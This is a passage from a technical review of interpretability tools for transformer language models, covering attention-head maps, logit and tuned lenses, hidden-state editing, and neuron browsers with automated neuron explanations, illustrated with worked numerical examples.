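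After these adjustments, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged $-0.94$ for BERT and $-0.79$ for GPT-2, where $-1$ would mean that a closer pair always has a higher dot product. These correlations use distances between the full vectors, and projecting the vectors onto a plane adds further distortion. Attention also operates within a single text, so a query from one text never interacted with a key from another, even if they lie next to each other on the map. Their closeness only suggests that they would interact if they were in the same text.

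### What the maps revealed

The opening screen shows the maps of all 144 heads in a grid, with one row per layer. Users can color the points by position in the sentence, search for a word in every map at once, or open one head's map and then a single sentence from it.

In BERT, several maps in layer 3 were spirals. Coloring one by position showed that the sentences ran from the outside of the spiral to the inside, and the sentence view confirmed that each token attended to the next. Maps made of many small clumps also came from heads that rely on position. In other heads, queries and keys for the same or similar words lay together, and tokens attended mostly to themselves and to other copies of the same word. These shapes changed little from one dataset to another. With pairs of sentences from a test of logical entailment, however, some later heads produced layered bands and attended to the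 start, middle and end of the text.

Yeh and colleagues also mapped a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. They gave it artificial images and found one head that arranged gray patches by brightness and another that arranged colored patches by hue. A third sorted striped patterns by the width and angle of the stripes. In the earliest layers, four heads linked each patch to its neighbor on the left, right, top or bottom. Heads in slightly later layers linked whole rows or columns.

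The most useful findings may be the unusual attention patterns. In one vision head, every patch attended only to itself, and the query and key weight matrices were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94. Many GPT-2 heads gave most of their attention to the first token, whatever it was. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that researchers have since studied this pattern in detail and proposed ways to reduce it.

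### What the experts thought

Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine learning researchers before building AttentionViz and four experts afterward, including two of the original five. Several of the four considered the all-heads view the most novel and valuable part. Two spotted GPT-2's attention to the first token without help. One liked the spirals but knew that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Another worried that so many heads and options might overwhelm people and asked for a summary. A third wanted a faster way to label heads.

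The experts commented on AttentionViz after seeing a demonstration and some of the findings, and no one measured whether the tool helped them answer questions about a model more accurately. Their feedback is still more than we have for Dodrio, for which Wang and colleagues only planned a user study.

Dodrio's colored circles provide roughly the requested summaries and labels. For someone who already wants to find the heads that track direct objects, a ranking is much faster than looking through 144 scatterplots. But Dodrio has no score for "attends to the first token", and a head that sorts words by some property outside the annotations would look pale. AttentionViz can reveal such a head if the user notices the shape and thinks of the right way to color it. Coloring AttentionViz's points by part of speech, which Yeh and colleagues suggest as an extension, would be a sensible way to combine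 the two approaches.

Neither tool's summary of a head uses the value vectors, which determine what information the head moves. Two heads with identical attention could therefore look the same in both tools while doing different things.

### From BERT to current models

No one appears to have used either tool in a published analysis of a language model from 2025 or 2026. Dodrio's examples use BERT and DistilBERT, and AttentionViz supports BERT, GPT-2 and two vision transformers. Research on grammar in language models also concentrates on BERT and its variants, which accounted for 58 percent of the results in the 337 articles reviewed in *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026).

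Later papers have reused Dodrio's basic design, a grid of heads colored by a score, more than its grammatical score. In *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) colored the grid by each head's importance for a task. When they analyzed a version of GPT-2 Large on multiple-choice questions, three of the five most important heads were in the first layer. *RECAP* (2026) uses such grids to find the heads that attend back to an image while a model reasons. In every model tested, ten heads, at most 4 percent of the total, accounted for at least 53 percent of this attention.

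Maps of every head are harder to scale up. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) automated the inspection of attention heatmaps from the StarCoder2 code models, which have between 720 and 1,920 heads. They trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of the heatmaps, used it to turn each heatmap into 512 numbers, and grouped similar heatmaps. Each model had up to 211 million heatmaps, too many to group together, so they processed each head separately. Some groups had square patterns that, to their knowledge, no one had described before, and these disappeared when the input was random tokens.

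The groups that the heads' heatmaps fell into also predicted whether the model's next token was correct, with 55 to 70 percent accuracy depending on the task. When the task was to predict line endings, switching off a few of the heads that mattered most for predicting correctness gave the largest model a net gain of 271 correct answers in 2,000. The model had originally got half of those 2,000 wrong, so the gain in ordinary use would depend on its usual error rate. Switching off hundreds of heads made every answer wrong.

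Newer architectures complicate AttentionViz's layout of one map per head. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each layer has 28 sets of queries but only four sets of keys, according to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), so each set of keys would appear in seven maps. Many heads also overlap in what they compute. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that in models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, a weighted sum of the vectors from two to five other heads often closely approximates a head's queries, keys and values. A tool for these models could perhaps group such heads and show one map for each group.

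Two of the researchers behind AttentionViz have since taken the query-key space to newer models. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of items followed by a category, such as fruits, and chose three heads that attended to the matching items. They then computed

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

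where each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many pairs of a query and a key. A standard matrix decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions responsible for the difference, and one direction per category was enough. On a map of only these directions, queries for fruit lined up with keys for fruit, and likewise for animals, vehicles, drinks and countries.

Lee and colleagues also tested the map with an intervention. When they swapped the category part of two keys, such as a fruit's and an animal's, much of the attention moved from the fruit to the animal. Swapping random directions had far less effect. Some attention stayed where it was, so the head must also use information that the five directions miss. They obtained similar results with Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025. The method partly addresses the expert's question about whether to trust the maps, but the user has to name the categories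 in advance, as with Dodrio's grammatical relations.

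## VisBERT, VISIT and InTraVisTo: following the residual stream through the layers

Dodrio and AttentionViz leave out the feed-forward networks, but the hidden state after each layer includes what those networks add. A tool can follow that state through the layers by plotting it as a point or by turning it into words.

### Tokens as moving points

*VisBERT*, a browser tool by van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), plots the tokens of a question and a passage as dots, with a slider for moving through BERT's layers. Van Aken and colleagues trained the BERT model further to answer questions by marking the start and end of the answer in the passage. The tool positions the dots by using PCA to reduce each layer's hidden states to two dimensions. Colors separate the question, the predicted answer, the supporting facts (the sentences a reader would need to find the answer) and the rest of the passage.

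They saw the same four phases in three datasets: SQuAD, with ordinary questions about a text; bAbI, with artificial puzzles; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In the first layers, tokens on similar topics lay close together. In the middle layers, the parts of a name came together, and names moved close to their attributes. In the third quarter of the layers, the question's tokens clustered with the supporting facts, sometimes with a separate cluster for each step of reasoning. In the last layers, the answer moved away from the other tokens and the earlier clusters dissolved. This last phase is the least surprising, because BERT's output layer has to separate the answer's tokens from all the others.

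Failed predictions looked different well before the final layer. When BERT gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong person, the question often appeared next to the wrong fact in the third phase. When the answer was of the wrong type, the phases often did not appear, and the tokens either formed one cloud or stayed in their topical clusters through every layer. Van Aken and colleagues did not count how often this happened, so we can't tell how reliably a user could spot a wrong answer this way.

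VisBERT also fits a new PCA for every layer, so the axes change each time the slider moves. A dot can jump even if its token has kept the same neighbors. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) introduces FlowLens, which avoids this by joining a prompt's vectors from all layers into one vector and applying PCA once to many prompts. Each prompt becomes a single point on shared axes, but the plot no longer shows individual tokens and layers.

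### StructLens: trees instead of dots

Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, do without a projection. At each layer, they measure the similarity of tokens $i$ and $j$ as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \|h_i - h_j\|}$$

and link every token to the most similar token before it. The links form a tree, which shows how the layer has organized the text.

To compare layers, they compute the share of connected four-token groups in the tree that are also consecutive in the text. For seven tokens, the share is 1 if each token links to the one before it, and 1 in 20 if they all link to the first. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the share rose until about halfway through the layers and then fell. Shuffling the input lowered it, so the pattern depends on normal word order. The peak fits with VisBERT's second phase, in which the parts of names come together, although the models are very different.

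*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) used these trees to compare translations of the same sentences. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the average vectors for every language had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.9 with English. However, the trees for Guarani, Jinghpaw and Aranese, which have little training data, were further from the English trees than those for German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian.

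Part of this gap may come from the tokenizer. The distance between two trees is the number of tokens that must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. If a sentence has 30 tokens in English and 60 in Guarani, the distance is at least 0.5, whatever the shapes of the trees.

### The logit lens

Neither dots nor trees show what a vector represents. VISIT and InTraVisTo label vectors with words, using a technique from 2020 called the logit lens. A model normally applies its output matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at any layer $\ell$:

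$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(\text{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. The result is a probability for each word in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the vocabulary has three words. Their columns in $W_U$ are $(2, 0)$ for "Tokyo", $(0, 2)$ for "Japan" and $(-1, -1)$ for "the". After "The capital of Japan is", the last token's state is $(1, 7)$ at layer 10. The model rescales a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates, which here is $\sqrt{(1 + 49)/2} = 5$, so the state becomes $(0.2, 1.4)$. The dot products with the three columns are 0.4, 2.8 and $-1.6$, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.08, 0.91 and 0.01. By layer 20, the state is $(7, 1)$:

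| Vector | After rescaling | Tokyo | Japan | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10: $(1, 7)$ | $(0.2, 1.4)$ | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Layer 20: $(7, 1)$ | $(1.4, 0.2)$ | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Change: $(6, -6)$ | $(1, -1)$ | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A tool would print "Japan" at layer 10 and "Tokyo" at layer 20. The last row shows the lens applied to what the layers in between added, which also gives "Tokyo".

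### Early layers and the tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents "Tokyo" in the direction that the output matrix uses for it, but training does not guarantee this. Suppose layer 3 stores everything a quarter-turn counterclockwise from its final direction, and later layers turn it back. A vector that will end up as $(7, 1)$ is then $(-1, 7)$ at layer 3, and the lens gives it the plausible but wrong label "Japan" with a probability of 94 percent.

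Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the problem varies a lot between models. The logit lens works fairly well for GPT-2. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens systematically favored some words, and at most layers its average word probabilities differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

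Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer while leaving the model itself unchanged:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts both so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The matrix can undo a rotation, and the vector can stand in for whatever the remaining layers add on average. In our example, $b_3 = 0$ and

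$$A_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

would turn $(-1, 7)$ back into $(7, 1)$, which reads as "Tokyo". The tuned lens was less biased and predicted the next token better in all the models Belrose and colleagues tested. The improvement can be large. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a decoding accuracy of 0.05 to 0.08 in the middle layers with the raw lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned one.

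But a lens trained to match the final answer may show that answer too early. If the state $(1, 7)$ at layer 10 nearly always leads to "Tokyo", a tuned lens is likely to print "Tokyo" there instead of the intermediate step, "Japan". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this objection, which motivated the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, introduced this method, which multiplies $h_\ell$ by a matrix that describes how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the last layer, averaged over many texts. If that matrix leaves vectors unchanged, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

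The raw version remains common because it needs no training and works on any model with accessible weights. Some researchers avoid the layers where it is weakest. For instance, *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses it only for the last ten layers.

### VISIT: a graph of words

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) applies the logit lens to nearly every vector inside GPT-2 and draws the results as a graph. The graph runs from left to right, following the last token of a prompt through one or more layers. Its nodes include hidden states, attention heads, the value vectors that heads retrieve from earlier tokens, and neurons. Each node is labeled with its top word, and its color shows how highly the model's final prediction ranks there. A full graph would have many thousands of nodes, so VISIT keeps only the strongest connections at each step, measured by attention weight, neuron activation or vector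 length.

For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the graph of one attention block shows "Tokyo" at under 1 percent in the block's input and 25 percent in its output. The two heads with the largest outputs are labeled "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". One head seems to have supplied the country and the other the type of place.

Katz and Belinkov also compared a VISIT graph with earlier findings about GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had intervened in the model and shown that some heads promote this name and others suppress it. In VISIT's graph of layer 10, one of the suppressing heads is red because "Mary" ranks last in its output.

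The same graph shows that reading a node in isolation can mislead. The attention block's output reads as "John", with "Mary" at about 2 percent. Once the model adds this output to the residual stream, the sum gives "Mary" almost 93 percent.

Some vectors don't translate into words. A head's output becomes readable only after it is multiplied by the output matrix that writes it to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov found that queries and keys shared almost no top words with each other or with the values, whichever way they were decoded, so users should be wary of the words on those nodes.

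While browsing the graphs, Katz and Belinkov noticed that certain neurons always seemed to be active. They checked 100 factual prompts and found that each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium had at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85 percent of the time. These neurons did not strongly favor any word, so they probably do little to select the answer. This casts doubt on VISIT's method of keeping the most active neurons, which assumes that they matter most. Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that this selection could mislead users.

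### InTraVisTo's grid

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) shows a whole text at once, including the tokens the model has generated. Columns are tokens, rows are layers, and each cell contains a decoded word. The user can display the hidden state after each layer, the state between attention and the feed-forward network, or only what attention or the feed-forward network added. Color can show the word's probability, how spread out the probability distribution is, or how much each component contributed.

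GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into tokens. Mistral and Llama models have two, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. Brunello and colleagues found that early layers make more sense when decoded with the first and late layers with the second. InTraVisTo offers either one, or a mixture for layer $l$ of $L$, which is the default:

$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right) W_{\text{in}}^\top + \frac{l}{L}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

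At layer 8 of 32, the mixture is three-quarters input matrix. A fourth option decodes with both and prints the more probable word.

The mixture needs no training, but Brunello and colleagues do not test its accuracy. The words in a column tend to change gradually from the input token at the bottom to the predicted token at the top, partly because of the mixture itself, which would tend to produce such a change even if the vectors stayed the same.

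### Two ways to draw the flow

InTraVisTo's second view is a Sankey diagram, in which the width of a band shows the size of a flow. The tool estimates each component's share from vector lengths. If a component adds $\delta$ to a state $x$, its share is

$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\delta\| + \|x\|}$$

In the Tokyo example, the change $(6, -6)$ has length 8.5 and the earlier state $(1, 7)$ has length 7.1, so the change gets 55 percent.

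The tool builds the diagram from the prediction down. If 100 units arrive at the top and the last feed-forward network has a share of 20 percent, 20 units pass through the network and 80 go around it. All 100 meet again in the state below, because that state was the network's input. If attention has a share of 30 percent there, 30 units spread over the tokens it attended to, and 70 continue straight down. The tool divides the 30 in proportion to the attention weights, averaged over all heads. This average may be misleading, since Katz and Belinkov found that only the few heads with the longest output vectors shared many top words with the whole attention block.

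A complete diagram of a 32-layer model is too tall and tangled to read, so users can limit it to the largest attention links. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) filters while building the diagram. The user picks one prediction, and the tool traces it backward, keeping an attention link or feed-forward block only if its estimated contribution exceeds an adjustable threshold.

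Clicking a link shows which head was mainly responsible for it. The tool displays the head's attention map beside a second map of how much each token contributed, since a head can attend strongly to a token without taking much from it. For feed-forward blocks, the tool lists the neurons that contributed most rather than the most active ones, which should reduce VISIT's problem with neurons that are always on. Users can apply the logit lens at every point.

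The tool estimates all contributions from a single run, which makes it about 100 times faster than methods that alter components one at a time. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters. They suggest uses such as finding components that amplify bias, but report no findings of their own. The tool's selection is more useful than InTraVisTo's for someone investigating one prediction in a large model, but it can't edit a hidden state and show what happens. Attribution graphs, a later method, trace predictions in a similar way through learned features.

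### Editing a hidden state

InTraVisTo does allow editing. To replace one word with another in a hidden state $h$, it computes

$$h' = h + (h \cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the words' decoder vectors, scaled to length 1. In the Tokyo example, these are $(0, 1)$ for "Japan" and $(1, 0)$ for "Tokyo". The dot product with $(1, 7)$ is 7, so the state becomes $(1, 7) + 7 \cdot (1, -1) = (8, 0)$.

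Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to reverse the number 13843234. It answered 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. At the position where the 8 belonged, the grid showed "8" for the output of one late feed-forward network but "3" for the later hidden states. In the flow diagram, that network's share was 1.7 percent, while the other contributions at that layer were at least 1.8 percent. The researchers suspected that the model had computed the right digit and then lost it. When they replaced "3" with "8" in the hidden state, the model wrote 432348313, which is the correct answer followed by an extra 3.

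The difference between 1.7 and 1.8 percent is too small to explain anything, and the edit does not show that the model had lost an 8, because a model may simply write whatever word you put into its hidden state. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested a similar edit in *MicroLens* on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They pushed the last token's state toward the answer to a different question, using the answer word's direction in the output matrix. From layers 6 to 8 onward, this made the wrong answer the top prediction at least 90 percent of the time.

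MicroLens combines the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and several kinds of edit in one grid. Zahedi and colleagues used it to separate what is readable from what the model uses. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Jacobian lens found "Texas" at the token "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last token. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Across 40 such pairs of states, the swap at the city gave the new capital 92 percent of the time, while the swap at the last token did so at most 8 percent of the time. Random edits never produced the new capital. A grid of words would show "Texas" in both places, but it would not show that only the first affects the choice of capital.

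The direction used for the edit also mattered. With directions from the logit lens, the swap at the city worked only 38 percent of the time. InTraVisTo's edits use similar decoder vectors, so the model may still be using the information even when an edit has no effect.

### Do the words help people?

None of the papers on these tools includes a user study, but Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran one on *PatchLens*, a similar grid for people without a background in AI research. Its users read hidden states through the raw logit lens and drag a cell from one prompt onto another to copy the vector. Of 61 participants, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, which teaches how a transformer is built. On a 13-question test about how language models generate text, the PatchLens group averaged 7.4 correct answers and the other group 8.7. Given the uncertainty, the true difference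 could be zero or nearly three questions in favor of Transformer Explainer.

The clearest difference was that twenty-one PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one Transformer Explainer user. Thirteen philosophy graduate students had tried this kind of exploration in an earlier workshop. Nine of the ten who completed it found something potentially interesting with the logit lens, such as "steward" ranking highly in the middle layers as the female counterpart of "pilot". They could not tell whether their findings would hold for other prompts, and several asked for a way to test whether the model used the information they had read with the lens.

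## Neuron browsers: from example texts to written explanations

The tools that decode hidden states start from one prompt, so their users cannot tell whether a finding would hold for other prompts. A neuron browser starts from one neuron in a feed-forward network and shows texts that activate it, drawn from a large corpus.

Neuroscope, a website that the researcher Neel Nanda released in 2022, is little more than a list of such texts. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), it covers 25 open models, some of which processed 9 billion tokens. For each neuron, the site shows the 20 passages with the highest activations. Each passage has 1,024 tokens, colored by activation, so a neuron's page can show as little as two millionths of the text the model processed.

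Reading even these short lists for every neuron in a model takes too long. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had an expert describe 100 neurons by hand, at about 3.6 minutes each. At that pace, describing all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take more than 18,000 hours.

### When the top examples mislead

A list of top examples can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues had linked one BERT neuron to songs in one corpus and dated events in another. In a third corpus, taken from novels, the neuron seemed to have yet another meaning, and its top examples included people pulling a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who had seen only one of these lists would have confidently given the neuron a single label.

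For example, suppose the neuron is the first of two coordinates, song questions lie near $(5, 4)$, and dated events lie near $(5, -4)$. Both activate the neuron at 5, although they are far apart in the space. If a corpus contains only song questions, the neuron looks like a song detector. The real corpora also occupied different regions, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector.

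Top examples also tend to be unusual sentences. In the question-and-answer corpus, the 1 percent of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But leaving out the outliers did not remove the illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several corpora. To look beyond the top examples, they also sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each. In any single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, so some meanings hold across corpora, but most trends were local to one kind of text.

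Their "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state for a marker at the start of each text, not feed-forward neurons, so the exact figures may not apply to neuron browsers. The sampling problem still applies, because a browser that lists top examples shows only the extremes of the corpus its makers chose.

One remedy is to display examples from the whole activation range. According to *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), OpenAI's Neuron viewer does this with separate lists for ranges such as the top 0.1 percent and the bottom 50 percent of activations. If the strongest examples are all about songs and the middling ones are not, the user can see that "songs" describes only the strongest activations.

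### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the reading to GPT-4. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the three steps:

1. **Explain.** Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and pick the five on which the neuron reaches its highest activations. Give GPT-4 these excerpts with the activation of every token, and have it write a short explanation.
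2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the explanation and some new excerpts without their activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction is an average weighted by probability, so if GPT-4 gives "4" and "6" a probability of 50 percent each, the prediction is 5.
3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predictions $s_i$:

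$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages. Suppose the explanation is "deadlines for handing in work" and the test text is one sentence:

| | The | essay | is | due | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Both averages are 3. The top of the fraction is $9 + 9 + 9 + 14 + 14 = 55$ and the bottom is 80, so the score is about 0.69. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 would have scored a perfect 1.

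A broader explanation, "dates and schedules", might lead to the same predictions and the same score, so the test also needs some ordinary text. Suppose we add "We met last Friday", which doesn't activate the neuron. With the narrow explanation, the simulator correctly predicts 0 for all four words, and its score over both sentences rises to 0.75. With the broad explanation, it predicts 10 for "Friday", and the score falls to 0.47. For this reason, Choi and colleagues, who used the same kind of scoring, tested each description on five random excerpts as well as the 20 strongest new ones.

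OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues report an average of 0.151. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues note that the best-scoring thousand were mainly in the early layers. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by people.

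The explanations did make the collection easier to browse. Bills and colleagues turned each explanation into a vector, clustered the vectors and had GPT-4 name each cluster, according to a passage Willison quotes in a blog post with the same title as the paper.

### What a score leaves out

A score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation. Lee and colleagues sampled neurons that had originally scored above 0.35 and had GPT-4 explain them again from the same kind of prompt. With GPT-3.5 as the simulator, the new explanations averaged 0.23. Selection probably accounts for part of the drop, since some neurons will have scored above 0.35 by luck, but we still can't compare scores from two systems directly.

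The effect of the prompt depended on which model wrote the explanations. The original prompt listed every token beside its activation. Lee and colleagues instead showed the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, which cut the prompt's length by more than half. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, five of the researchers rated them without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and the average rating was 4.3 out of 5 with the new prompt, up from 3.5 with the original. When GPT-4 wrote them, the ratings hardly differed.

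An explanation with a good correlation can also be wrong about many texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter test to the GPT-2 XL explanations. An explanation passes only if the neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the stated concept and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates. The paper also reports interventions on the neurons to test whether they carried the concept through the model's computation, which showed little or no such effect.

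This second failure is less surprising, because the method doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help count sentences. The explanation "activates on periods" would score equally well in both cases.

A label without a score deserves even less trust. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has two unscored labels for one neuron in GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo described the neuron as responding to names of people and places, while GPT-5 wrote that it responds to a particular basketball player and to runs of repeated numerals.

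### Neuron to Graph and DeepDecipher

Written explanations are hard for software to search precisely or compare. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead summarize each neuron as a graph of tokens. They worked with a six-layer model with 18,432 neurons and built each neuron's graph from ten of its 20 Neuroscope passages.

In each passage, the software finds the token with the highest activation and removes everything else. It then puts the preceding tokens back one by one until the activation reaches half its original value. To find which of these tokens matter, it replaces each in turn with padding. It then uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to generate substitutes for the important ones, and keeps any that still produce at least half the activation. Finally, it merges the shortened examples into one graph, with activating tokens in red and the context required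 for activation in blue.

In the graph, a user sees a few linked words instead of the 20 long passages Neuroscope would print. For example, one late-layer neuron responded to text about reptiles. Its activation jumped whenever the context included "idae", the ending of family names such as "Gekkonidae", and the graph shows that link without the words in between.

A graph can also predict where its neuron will fire, so Foote and colleagues could test it without using a language model to simulate the neuron. On the ten held-back passages, the graphs' average F1 score was 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. A plain list of tokens that had activated the neuron before scored 0.53 and 0.27. Neurons in later layers respond to more abstract properties, which a graph of exact tokens can't capture well. The test was also favorable, because the passages all came from the top 20 and the model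 used an activation function that encourages neurons with a single meaning.

The graphs are most useful for searching. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that fires on almost any repeated sequence by looking for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as the activating token. They also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same graph, including a pair with one neuron in layer 1 and the other in layer 4.

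DeepDecipher offers this search on a website. Users can search by word or by neuron number. Each neuron's page shows its Neuroscope passages and, where these exist, its graph, similar neurons and GPT-4's explanation. In the six-layer model, a search for "apple" narrows the 18,432 neurons to eight. Garde and colleagues read the eight neurons' graphs and judged that five were about the company, two were about the fruit and one was unclear.

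They also counted 20 neurons for "love", nine for "happy" and none for "morose", and took this as support for earlier findings about the emotional intelligence of language models. The counts are weak evidence for this, because the search finds only tokens that appear in a graph, and common words are more likely to appear in one. At the time of the paper, only one of the 25 models had graphs, and only two had GPT-4's explanations. Garde and colleagues acknowledge that they had barely tested whether people can use the site.

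### Transluce's descriptions of Llama

Choi and colleagues at the research organization Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took examples from both chat logs and web pages, which partly follows the advice to use several corpora. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so each neuron has two lists of examples and two descriptions. For instance, one neuron's most negative examples mention Puget Sound and the Pacific Northwest, while some of its most positive ones mention the East Coast.

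The main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. A language model wrote 25 candidates for each list, and a simulator scored them all. For a neuron in the last layer, one early candidate was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. Another candidate, word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The examples came from legal notices, software bug reports and texts in Russian and Italian, so a person skimming them for a common topic could easily have missed the pattern.

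On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human expert's scored 0.55. The simulator had been trained on similar automated descriptions, which might have raised their scores, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary language model as the simulator. The automated descriptions still scored higher, averaging 0.38 to the expert's 0.34. The whole database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

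A user of the published page first picks a neuron and sees its highlighted examples beside the description and its score. In Transluce's observability interface, the user starts from something the model did. The interface uses the descriptions to find neurons by meaning, and an AI assistant groups the ones relevant to the user's question. The user can then edit a whole group and see how the model's behavior changes. The assistant sometimes fails to produce informative groups.

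The interface also exposed a weakness in the descriptions, which can be accurate for a neuron's strongest examples but wrong for the prompt that the user cares about. The neurons that contributed most to a behavior sometimes had activations well below the top range, where no one had checked the labels. Some neurons labeled "bible" were active on texts that had nothing to do with the Bible, possibly because of superposition.

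*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several descriptions instead of one. A language model lists everything that seems to activate the neuron, splits the list into single conditions and groups similar ones. It then rewrites each group's description several times, using the simulation score as feedback. In the layers studied, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had about five meanings on average, and those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B had between two and three. The rewriting raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10. The number of meanings depends partly on how finely the method splits and groups the conditions, so it is only a rough guide to how mixed a neuron is. The method still uses the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, so it misses meanings that appear only at lower activations.

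### GLUScope and the four sign combinations

Separate lists for positive and negative activations are still not enough for many current models. In a gated neuron, which Llama, OLMo and Gemma models all use in some form, the activation is a product of two numbers:

$$\text{activation} = \text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The neuron computes $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ from the hidden state with two different weight vectors. (Gemma uses a slightly different function in place of Swish.) Either number can be positive or negative, and Swish shrinks negative inputs without removing them:

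| $x_{\text{gate}}$ | $x_{\text{in}}$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
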